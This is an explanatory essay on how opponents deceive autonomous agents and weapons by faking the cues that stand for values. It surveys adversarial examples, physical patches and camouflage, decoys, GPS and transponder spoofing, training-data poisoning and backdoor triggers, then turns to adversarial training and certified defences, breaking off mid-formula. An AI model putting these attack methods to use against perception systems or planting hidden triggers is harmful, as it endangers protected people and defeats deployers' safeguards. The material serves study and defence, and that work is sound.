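# How opponents deceive autonomous agents by faking the cues that stand for values

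## Values, cues and what it means to fake one

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person to approve each action. Examples include driverless cars, trading programs and some weapons. Fully autonomous lethal systems may already be appearing in combat, at least in limited form, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). People can deceive autonomous agents by faking the signs the agents rely on. An army can paint a false marking on a truck, and a loan applicant can tidy up the few figures that a lender's software scores.

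An agent's values are the things the people behind it want it to protect or pursue, such as sparing the wounded or stopping an attack. A camera records light, a receiver picks up radio signals, and a radar measures distance and speed, but no sensor detects a value. Designers therefore choose a cue, something a sensor can measure, and have the agent treat it as a sign that a value is at stake. The mapping is the rule that leads from the cue to a judgement of value. Engineers may write it by hand, or a model may learn it from examples. The deployer is the party that fields the agent, and the opponent is the party that tries to make it misjudge. An opponent spoofs the agent by causing it to misjudge with a false cue or by suppressing a true one.

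For example, an autonomous sentry might guard the road into a military camp. Its deployer wants it to stop attackers and spare medical vehicles. The sentry identifies an attacker by the shape and heat of an armed vehicle within a set distance. It recognises a medical vehicle by three cues: a marking such as a red cross, a transponder code (a radio signal that identifies the vehicle), and movement consistent with evacuating casualties. If any two cues match, the sentry holds its fire. The deployer cares whether the vehicle is doing medical work, but a truck full of explosives can display all three cues.

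### From a value to something a sensor can measure

Engineers routinely turn values into cues. Van de Poel (2024) argues in *Design for values* that values are too general and abstract to guide a design directly, so designers translate them first into norms for a particular setting and then into design requirements. For the sentry, the value is the lives of the wounded, the norm is "do not fire on medical vehicles", and the requirement is the two-out-of-three rule. Designers have a good deal of freedom in this translation. In Van de Poel's example of a health app, designers who understand privacy as secrecy will collect as little data as possible, while designers who understand it as control will collect more and build an interface that lets users decide who gets which data.

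Military worth is no easier to measure than medical status. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a weapon that searches for tanks by comparing heat, electromagnetic, acoustic or visual signatures with the profile of a tank. Under the law of war, however, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank will nearly always meet this test, but a bridge may meet it one week and fail it the next because the enemy has stopped using it, though its signature stays the same.

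Some philosophers think the problem affects any choice of cue. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports a 2025 talk in which Ruth Chang of Oxford called it a basic mistake of AI design to assume that a measurable stand-in can track a value across a wide range of circumstances. Chang's example was hiring software that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, and so marks down good candidates whose CVs look different. Even if her claim is too general, a cue that fails to track a value in only some cases is still a problem, because an opponent can look for those cases.

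### Values without a common scale

The sentry also has to serve several values at once: the lives of protected people, the mission of holding the camp, and the lives of the deployer's own troops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) defines values as incommensurable when their worth cannot be reduced to a common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up Isaiah Berlin's argument that many human values are incommensurable. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If Berlin was right, no such function can represent human values completely.

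Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a test for whether two options are incommensurable. Suppose a commander must choose between firing on an ambulance that may be fake and letting it through, and ranks neither option above the other. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a few more seconds of warning for the soldiers in the camp, would make that option preferable. If the commander still has no preference after the improvement, the options are incommensurable rather than equal. Wang acknowledges a minority of philosophers who hold that only ignorance makes such choices hard.

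Most software does not signal when it faces such a choice. The planner in a driverless car typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-keeping and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang observes that nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear risk. A similar sum for the sentry would need a number for how much a wounded passenger counts relative to a soldier in the camp.

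Thresholds and prohibitions let designers avoid naming one, and they suit war especially well because so much of the law of war already takes the form of prohibitions. Van de Poel lists this approach, satisficing, among the standard ways of handling conflicts of value: designers set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets all the minimums. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, give a compact formal version. Prohibitions mark out an acceptable region AR, and the agent looks for the best action inside it:

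a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and v(s, a) measures how well the action serves the value the agent pursues. For the sentry, firing on a medical vehicle is outside AR, no matter how much it would help defend the camp.

This arrangement is vulnerable because an action is either inside the region or outside it, and the sentry infers the situation s from its cues. An opponent who alters the cues can therefore move an action across the boundary, and even a narrow crossing is enough. Weighted sums also have tipping points, but those move whenever any other term changes. A threshold on a single cue stays where the deployer set it, so an opponent can find it by trial and then use it again.

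Where a threshold is set also determines which mistakes the agent will make. A false positive is registering a target or hazard that is not there. A false negative is missing a real one, or wrongly treating it as protected. The same Lieber Institute article gives the hypothetical example of a drone that correctly identifies 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles and misses the rest (false negatives), but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle (false positives). Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in a primer on designing values into autonomous weapons, remarks that values are "particularly tangible in relation to thresholds", including the tolerance for each kind of error. Under the sentry's two-out-of-three rule, an ambulance with a broken transponder is safe, but an attacker has to fake only two cues. If the deployer requires all three, the attacker's task becomes harder,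 but the ambulance loses its protection.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote an early, detailed design of this type for armed robots. He called it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and can block or modify the proposal.

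A proposed attack must pass several checks. The perception system classifies the object, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty that must exceed a threshold the deployer sets before the mission. The governor then checks a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as those against attacking hospitals, cultural property, or anything outside the mission area. If any prohibition applies, the weapon does not fire. Next, at least one rule must require the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Finally, the governor looks for the combination of weapon and release point that does the least harm, and compares the expected damage with a table. In the prototype, a target with a military necessity of 2 out of 5 justified low collateral damage but not medium, and only a target at level 5 justified high. Arkin's team described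 these values as hypothetical.

Arkin's team ran the prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral and held its fire because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. In both scenarios, the aircraft had already identified its target correctly, so the simulations tested the rules but not the reliability of the cues. The team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the work.

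An opponent who knows the gates can exploit them one at a time. Soldiers can blur their outline to keep the certainty below the threshold, or gather beside a cemetery. They can also pretend to surrender, since the governor reclassifies surrendered fighters as noncombatants. *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) objects that the governor's fixed limits are inflexible and often open to exploitation. Fighters in a city might hide their weapons or briefly put them down, and the system might no longer recognise them as combatants. The paper accepts that pre-set limits may work for defensive systems at sea or in the air, where it is easier to tell who is who, but rejects them for use on the ground.

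Arkin's more recent work shifts from building the governor to testing such weapons. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues start from the claim that a weapon acts ethically and break it into smaller claims until observable evidence can prove each one. They then run many simulated variants of a mission, including the one with the hospital and the taxi, and score the weapon's readiness. This should expose many ordinary faults, but the scores still depend on what a test can observe, so they cover deception only as far as the testers have thought to include it.

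### Hiding, showing and claiming protection

An opponent can hide a true cue, show a false one, or claim protected status, which makes it illegal to attack people such as civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers.

Hiding a cue usually produces a false negative. Attackers might screen an engine's heat so that the sentry does not register an armed vehicle. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows a detection program missing a person whose T-shirt has an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that works as long as all of it is in view. Hiding a cue can also produce a false positive. If an opponent jams a real ambulance's transponder and covers its red cross with mud, the sentry loses two of the cues that kept the ambulance safe.

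Showing a false cue produces a false positive. A dummy tank may draw the sentry's fire, using up its ammunition and revealing its position. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes worse possibilities. Banners could cause a weapon to fire at the buildings they hang on, which might be apartments. An opponent could also cause a system to classify the deployer's own tanks as enemy tanks, or handbags near a market as rifles.

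An opponent who fakes protected status exploits the agent's restraint. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, opens with a scenario similar to the sentry's. A surveillance system classifies a convoy as medical because its transponder codes are humanitarian, its movement fits an evacuation, and its digital signatures match a registry of protected vehicles. A second system accepts the classification and withholds fire. The convoy, made up of unmanned carriers, then releases armed drones.

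Lawyers separate this last kind of deception from the others. A ruse is a deception that the law of war permits, such as camouflage or a decoy. Perfidy invites an adversary's confidence that the law requires protection, with intent to betray that confidence. A 1977 treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. The damage can outlast the attack, because forces that have been deceived by a fake convoy may not trust a real one. White, Kwik and Velenczei also describe what they call a compliance paradox: the more faithfully a military builds its systems to respect protected status, the more an unscrupulous enemy can gain by faking it.

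### Why an opponent is different from noise

Every sensor makes mistakes, even when no one is trying to deceive it. Snow covers a marking, a transponder fails, or a tractor looks like a tank at dusk. Engineers call such disturbances noise, and they can measure how often noise leads to error and decide whether the rate is tolerable. An opponent is a different problem because he searches for the agent's mistakes. Kwik gives the example of a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed in 2017. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from many angles, with around 90 percent certainty. Confusing a turtle with a rifle now and then would be a minor fault, but the researchers had designed this turtle to cause that error.

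A low error rate in testing offers less protection against an opponent than against random noise. Suppose the sentry wrongly accepts one disguise in a thousand. An opponent who can try a thousand disguises, in the field or on a copy of the software, needs only the one that works and can then put it on every vehicle.

Precautions against noise can give an opponent something new to exploit. To protect school buses from the imaginary drone, Trumbull suggests flying it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. Both measures make sense because buses are empty at night and do not react to the drone's settings. But an enemy commander who learned of the 500-foot rule could protect armoured vehicles by parking them beside a school.

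### Six views on what to do

Many engineers hope that better sensors and models will let the agent perceive enough of the scene to make faking too difficult or too expensive. Others expect people to game any fixed rule, however good the sensors, and want designers to account for this when they choose the rule. Some would keep the criteria secret so that opponents don't know which cues to fake. Supporters of disclosure object that opponents may learn the criteria anyway, while honest parties, such as ambulance crews, need to know which cues to show. Another proposal is to protect the cues through legal penalties for misuse and through authentication, which means technical proof that a signal comes from the party it names. Still others think machines should report what they measure and leave the judgement of value to people.

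Several of these could be combined, but their supporters disagree about whether deceptions that succeed in a laboratory also succeed in the field, whether an agent that understands more is harder to fool, and how quickly opponents learn a secret rule. They also disagree about the law, especially about whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy and who is responsible when a deceived machine kills the wrong people.

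## How camouflage, patches, decoys and false signals mislead machine perception

An agent's judgement comes at the end of a chain. An object such as a truck reflects light, gives off heat and perhaps broadcasts a radio code. A sensor turns these signals into numbers, and a model that engineers trained on labelled examples turns the numbers into a label such as "armed vehicle" or "ambulance". An opponent can interfere with any of these links, including the training data. The link he chooses determines what he needs to know and what the deployer would have to change to stop him.

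Several of the methods are much older than AI. Camouflage paint and thermal screens change how an object looks or how much heat it shows. Smoke blocks the signal. Kwik points out that it works against laser-guided bombs because they need a clear line of sight to the target, and jamming works against drones because they depend on radio links. A bright light aimed at a camera overloads the sensor. In all these cases the information never reaches the model, so a better model can recover little of it. But the deployer can often tell that something is wrong because the picture goes white or the link drops. Deceptions aimed at the trained model are harder to notice, because every component keeps working and the agent still produces a confident answer.

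### Why a trained model can be confident and wrong

Engineers train a model to recognise a tank by giving it labelled pictures rather than a written definition. A training program adjusts the model's weights until its labels match the engineers' labels. The resulting model may be accurate on average and still fail in ways that no person would. In Kwik's example, a model works in the heaviest snowstorm but fails because of a bumper sticker. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause such a failure.

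Confidence is a poor guide to these mistakes, partly because of how a classifier calculates it. The network gives each label k a score s(k), and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(r)), where the sum runs over all labels r

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. With two labels scored 10 and 5, the first gets a probability of more than 99 percent. Scores of −5 and −10 give the same probability, although they might suggest that the picture resembles neither label. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes much of the damage to this way of computing probabilities combined with the classifier's reliance on weighted sums. Classifiers with different output stages kept more of their accuracy under strong attack, and their confidence fell as the attacks grew stronger.

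Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes almost certain about inputs far from anything in the training data. These networks divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Almost any straight path outwards ends in an unbounded region where the scores change at different rates, so the highest score pulls further ahead of the rest without limit and the probability of that class approaches 100 percent. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, but they cite many cases in which networks gave high confidence to images unlike their training data. A certainty threshold like the one in Arkin's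 ethical governor would let such images through.

More surprisingly, a tiny change to a familiar picture can have the same effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights of about 0.01. An opponent who shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by 15. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.04. Later measurements cast doubt on the linear part of this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how outputs change between an ordinary picture and its altered version, and found that they change less linearly in that direction than in random ones.

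Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature f as any number that one can compute from a picture x. With a correct label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is also robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the opponent is allowed to make:

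E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A dog's ears and tail are robust features. Photographs also contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two because both improve accuracy.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new label for each photograph at random. They altered each photograph very slightly until a standard model gave it the new label, then filed it under that label. To a person, the collection looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be filed under "ship". They trained a fresh model on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3 percent right, against 95.3 percent for a model with normal training and about 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, they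 gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, and the model still got 43.7 percent right. It could have learned anything useful only from the faint alterations, so those alterations must carry real evidence about the classes.

The deployer of the sentry at the camp gate chose three cues for a medical vehicle, but if a trained model does the recognising, it may also depend on cues that nobody chose or can see. An opponent may find these cues before the deployer does. He may not need access to the deployer's model, because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar faint patterns, and an alteration that fools one will often fool another.

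Not every adversarial example fits this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit faint but real patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. An opponent can slightly change many overlapping features at once so that their combined effect activates the one he wants. As in Goodfellow's account, small effects add up, but here they come from features inside the network.

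Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that stored 100 features in 20 units. More overlap between features made the networks easier to fool, and training them on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not change it to test whether vulnerability changed too. Elimadi (2026) connects the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* He argues that training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. He still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

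### The turtle and the objective behind it

Most early adversarial examples were image files, and they often stopped working when someone printed them and moved the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the camera's movements in the calculation. Their method looks for the altered object x′ that does best on average over many views:

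x′ = argmax E[log P(y | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

x is the original object and y is the wrong label the opponent wants. Each t is one way of viewing the object, with its own angle, distance and lighting, and E is the average over all the views the opponent chooses to cover. The first part makes the wrong label as probable as possible across those views. The second part limits the visible change, where d measures how different the altered and original objects look from the same view and ε is the largest average difference allowed.

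For solid objects, the researchers altered only the surface colours. A program rendered the object in a batch of random poses, calculated which colour changes would make the wrong label more probable, applied them and repeated this with new poses. For objects they meant to print, they also simulated camera noise, uneven lighting and the 3D printer's colour errors. The method needs full access to the classifier, because it has to calculate how each colour affects the output.

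The turtle that Kwik describes came from this experiment. The team picked "rifle" at random as the wrong label to aim for and photographed the printed turtle 100 times from different positions. InceptionV3, a standard image classifier of the time, labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in only 2. A printed baseball with "espresso" as its target label was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled espresso, 31 given another wrong label and 10 labelled baseball. The classifier recognised unaltered versions of both objects every time. The other wrong labels were often related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

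Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to work for views outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible change. The experiment refuted the suggestion that changes of viewpoint alone would protect real systems. But InceptionV3 dates from 2015, and the turtle is best taken as proof that such objects can exist.

### From stickers to person detectors

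An opponent who doesn't mind a visible change can drop the limit. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a round sticker that works beside an object instead of on it. They averaged over positions and background images as well as angles and sizes, so an opponent can use the sticker without knowing the scene in advance. In their demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97 percent confidence. With the sticker next to the banana, it reported a toaster with 99 percent confidence.

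The patch works partly because a classifier has to give one label to a whole photograph, even if it contains several things, so it learns to pick out whatever stands out most. Brown and colleagues designed the patch to stand out more than any real object, and it was much more effective than a picture of an actual toaster. Patches they trained on four classifiers also worked on a fifth, but had to be larger than a patch designed for a single known model.

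Detectors, by contrast, draw a box around each object in the scene and label every box separately, which is closer to what a surveillance camera or a weapon needs. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that made a detector miss all the objects in an image, wherever the patch was placed. Brown and colleagues had underestimated this risk, expecting a detector to label the sticker as a toaster and detect the other objects as usual.

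Early physical attacks on detectors used stop signs, which all look much the same. People are harder to hide because they differ in build, clothing and posture. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) hid people from YOLOv2, a popular detector, with a printed square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body. YOLOv2 gives each possible box an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. The patch lowers this score, and once it falls below the alarm threshold, the detector no longer reports the person. Two further terms in the calculation used to design the patch kept its colours printable and its pattern smooth.

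The researchers digitally inserted the patch into photographs of pedestrians and measured what percentage of the people detected in the untouched photographs the detector still found. A square of random noise reduced this to 87 percent, so covering part of the body accounts for some of the effect. The best patch reduced it to 26 percent, while one that attacked only the label "person" reduced it to 78 percent. Attacks on the label tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one patch came to resemble a teddy bear. The researchers also filmed people holding printed patches. These seemed to work quite well if held in the right position, but the researchers gave no count. The patches worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

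### Clothing and vehicle patterns in 2026

Researchers have since moved from flat squares to patterns that cover a whole body or vehicle, often in colours that also blend into the background. In three examples from 2026, physical tests established less than simulations did about what such patterns can do. Two of the three use average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it raises false alarms.

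In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. On rendered human figures, their pattern hid the person from Faster R-CNN, the detector they had designed it against, 93 percent of the time. It succeeded between 40 and 96 percent of the time on seven other detectors. The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, tiled over the same figures, hid them from Faster R-CNN less than 3 percent of the time. Success depended heavily on the detector used in the design. A second version, designed against YOLOv8, worked 67 percent of the time on that detector but only 14 percent on YOLOv9.

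In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) did the same for cars. They argue that averaging over views, as the turtle's designers did, can leave particular angles or lighting conditions where the pattern fails. Their program searches for these cases and adjusts the pattern to work in them. In a driving simulator, the pattern cut the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 0.53 to 0.02. Average precision fell far less for two large vision models trained on much broader data, from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP.

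Camouflage designed to fool a detector can depend heavily on its colours. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns that look like ordinary military splinter camouflage, keeping the colours fixed and adjusting only the shapes. On simulated people, the best pattern cut a detector's average precision to 0.26, compared with 0.70 for random shapes in the same colours. It also worked to varying degrees on other recent YOLO detectors. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the shapes but used a different set of colours. Changing a single colour weakened the pattern less, though lightening one dark green restored about 0.17 of the lost precision. Faded dye or poor printing might therefore make such a pattern less effective, but the researchers left physical tests for later.

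The other two teams did run small physical tests of their patterns. Lou and colleagues put printed stickers on a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern under three kinds of lighting. The average precision of YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, fell from 0.91 to 0.28. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. Yan and colleagues printed their pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer from a drone. They report that it remained effective against five detectors as the wearer moved and the viewpoint changed. However, they designed it using only camera angles from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which excludes the view of a drone looking steeply down.

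These patterns mostly target ordinary cameras, and there is no reason to expect a coloured print to affect radar. But the Voronoi study cites earlier work in which insulating material, arranged in patterns like QR codes, also fooled thermal detectors, even while the wearer was moving.

### Decoys

A decoy is an object built to give off the cues of something more valuable or more dangerous. An inflatable tank with a heater inside has a real tank's outline and some of its warmth. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, sends radar waves back to their source, so a small raft can return as strong an echo as a ship. The sensor measures the heat or echo correctly, and the model labels it as its engineers intended. The mistake is inferring value from the cue when nothing of military worth is producing it.

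A decoy can therefore work even if the model has no flaw. Its builder doesn't need a copy of the software, just a good guess about which cues the model uses. A decoy can also fool a human observer, whereas anyone can see that the printed turtle is a turtle. More training may teach a model to ignore an adversarial pattern, but it will help against a decoy only if the real object has some measurable cue that the decoy lacks, such as tracks in the mud or a running engine.

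The cost of copying a target's signatures is the main limit on decoys. If Trumbull's tank-hunting weapon checks only one kind of signature, a cheap dummy may fool it. If it requires several to match, the decoy may have to be warm, noisy, electrically active and the right shape, and may become too expensive to build in large numbers.

### False positions and identities

People have long deceived one another with false messages as well as false objects. Kwik recounts that during the Second World War the British fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Autonomous agents can be deceived in a similar way when they accept messages whose sender they cannot check.

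False signals can mislead a satellite navigation receiver, which works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Many civilian receivers can't confirm that a signal came from a satellite, so a transmitter on the ground can send imitations timed to match a different location. The receiver then reports the wrong position, even though its calculations are correct. Software can easily detect jamming, because it leaves the receiver with no position, but the false position looks plausible.

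A false position can also corrupt judgements that seem unrelated to navigation. An agent that is wrong about its own location will still apply the mission-area limit in Arkin's governor, or Trumbull's 500-foot rule, but in the wrong place.

Identity messages have the same weakness. Ships broadcast their name, position and course through the Automatic Identification System, and aircraft use a similar system called ADS-B. In their basic form, neither includes proof of who sent the message, so someone can broadcast the position of a ship that does not exist or use the name of a real one. If the sentry's transponder check relies on a fixed code, an opponent can record a real ambulance's code and broadcast it from a truck, and the truck will pass the check.

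### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An opponent can also tamper with an agent's training data before the agent reaches the field. Kwik compares this poisoning to slipping an extra instruction into a training course for soldiers, so that they always rush to the centre of any room with a red carpet. Spammers can poison a mail filter by sending it harmless messages that resemble spam, until it learns to ignore real spam. In a more elaborate version, called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger chosen by the opponent. In one experiment, a program for reading handwritten digits output "8" whenever the image had a single extra pixel in the corner. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers would have to include the trigger by chance. Military developers are vulnerable to poisoning because labelled pictures of military equipment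 are scarce, which tempts them to use public datasets, adapt existing models or hire outside labellers. The Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for a drone project. If a fleet runs on copies of one poisoned model, the same trigger will work on every machine.

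## The case that better perception can close the gap

Many of the deceptions that succeed in experiments exploit a defect in one model or one sensor. The turtle fooled InceptionV3, and clothing that hid people from YOLOv8 mostly failed against YOLOv9. Engineers can find and reduce defects, and many of them expect that deceiving an autonomous agent will eventually stop being worth the trouble. They don't need to make it impossible. An opponent profits from a fake only if

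p · G > C

where p is the chance that the fake works, G is what success is worth to him and C is what the fake costs. Suppose that getting a truck past the sentry is worth $100,000 to an attacker and the disguise costs $5,000. He comes out ahead if the disguise works more than one time in twenty. Better perception can lower p by making the model harder to fool, or raise C by forcing him to copy more of what a real ambulance gives off.

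### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the standard way to lower p. A program attacks the model while it is still learning, and the model then learns the correct labels for the altered pictures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the task as

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

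Here θ stands for the weights of the model f, x is a training picture, y is its correct label and δ is the alteration. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers usually set the limit ε at 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step scale of brightness. For CIFAR-10 they usually set it at 8/255.

The inner part of the formula is a search for the most damaging alteration. The program calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone past ε, and repeats. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered picture correctly. Old alterations may not work on the new weights, so the program must search again for every batch of pictures. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues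 cite, this makes training 3 to 30 times slower.

Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by doing most of the training on shrunken pictures with short searches, then finishing with larger pictures and longer searches. This let them train a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images, far beyond the scale of earlier adversarial training. Model size and data had to grow together. With ImageNet alone, the largest model in their comparison was slightly less robust than a smaller one, but it became the more robust of the two when they added a bigger collection.

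### How robust the best models are

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly after an attack has altered them within a set limit. It can be zero for a model without a defence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that labelled 94.78 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but none under attack.

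*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared undefended models with 186 defended ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entry dates from 2024. The table gives its figures for the most robust model on each collection. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Collection | Most robust model, ordinary pictures | Same model, under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary pictures |
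|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model that scored 83.9 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 71.0 percent under attack, where the best earlier model in their comparison had scored 59.6 percent. Their model also resisted two kinds of alteration that were absent from its training, and they saw no sign that the gains from scale were levelling off.

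Defending a model against attack usually makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. Some of the gap in the table arises because the best undefended models have stronger designs, so Bunzel also compared each defended ImageNet model with an undefended model of the same design. The defended models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. A sentry with such a model would misread more real ambulances even when no one attacked it. This loss may not be permanent, however. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that a defended version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, equalled or beat undefended versions on unaltered pictures. Its developers used adversarial training on large, diverse data from the start. Two earlier methods, which added robustness to a finished CLIP model, had lost 45 to 50 points on one difficult test.

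A robust accuracy of 71 percent is an average over pictures, but an opponent can choose his picture and so fail less often. If he can try ten trucks or camera angles on a copy of the model, and the results are independent, the chance that the model misreads at least one is 1 − 0.71¹⁰, or about 97 percent. But the test also overstates the attacker's chances in some ways. It lets him adjust every pixel of a digital file, and most of the attacks have full access to the model, which few people painting a truck will have. And 16 of the 29 points of error come from pictures that the model misreads without any attack.

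### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Published defences have a poor record. Researchers often tested a new defence against existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence can design an attack for it. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye, who led the turtle experiment, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel. Some, for example, scrambled the picture at random before the model processed it, and others added a step that made the calculation useless. Standard attacks then failed, although pictures that could fool the model still existed.

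The three researchers replaced the spoiled step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the random scrambling much as Athalye had averaged over camera angles for the turtle. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two of the nine used forms of adversarial training and did not depend on a spoiled gradient. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues got past thirteen newer defences, even though the inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that adversarial training against one kind of attack may leave a model vulnerable to others.

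Defenders reply that testing has improved. RobustBench, a benchmark launched in 2020, scores models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. When researchers ran AutoAttack on published defences, nearly all proved less robust than their inventors had reported. RobustBench also restricts defences that rely on randomness or run their own search while classifying, because these often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. Outsiders can also submit attacks tailored to a particular model, so developers cannot simply tune their defences to AutoAttack.

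These measures make the 2018 failures less likely to recur, and adversarial training has kept a good part of its benefit under much harder tests. Still, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, any score from an attack is an upper bound on robustness, because someone may find a stronger attack.

### Guarantees against every small change

A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no attack within a stated limit, known or unknown, can change the answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard analysis of one such method, randomised smoothing, in 2019. The agent makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the model label them all, and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label comes up with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no alteration smaller than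 R can change the winner:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into standard deviations.

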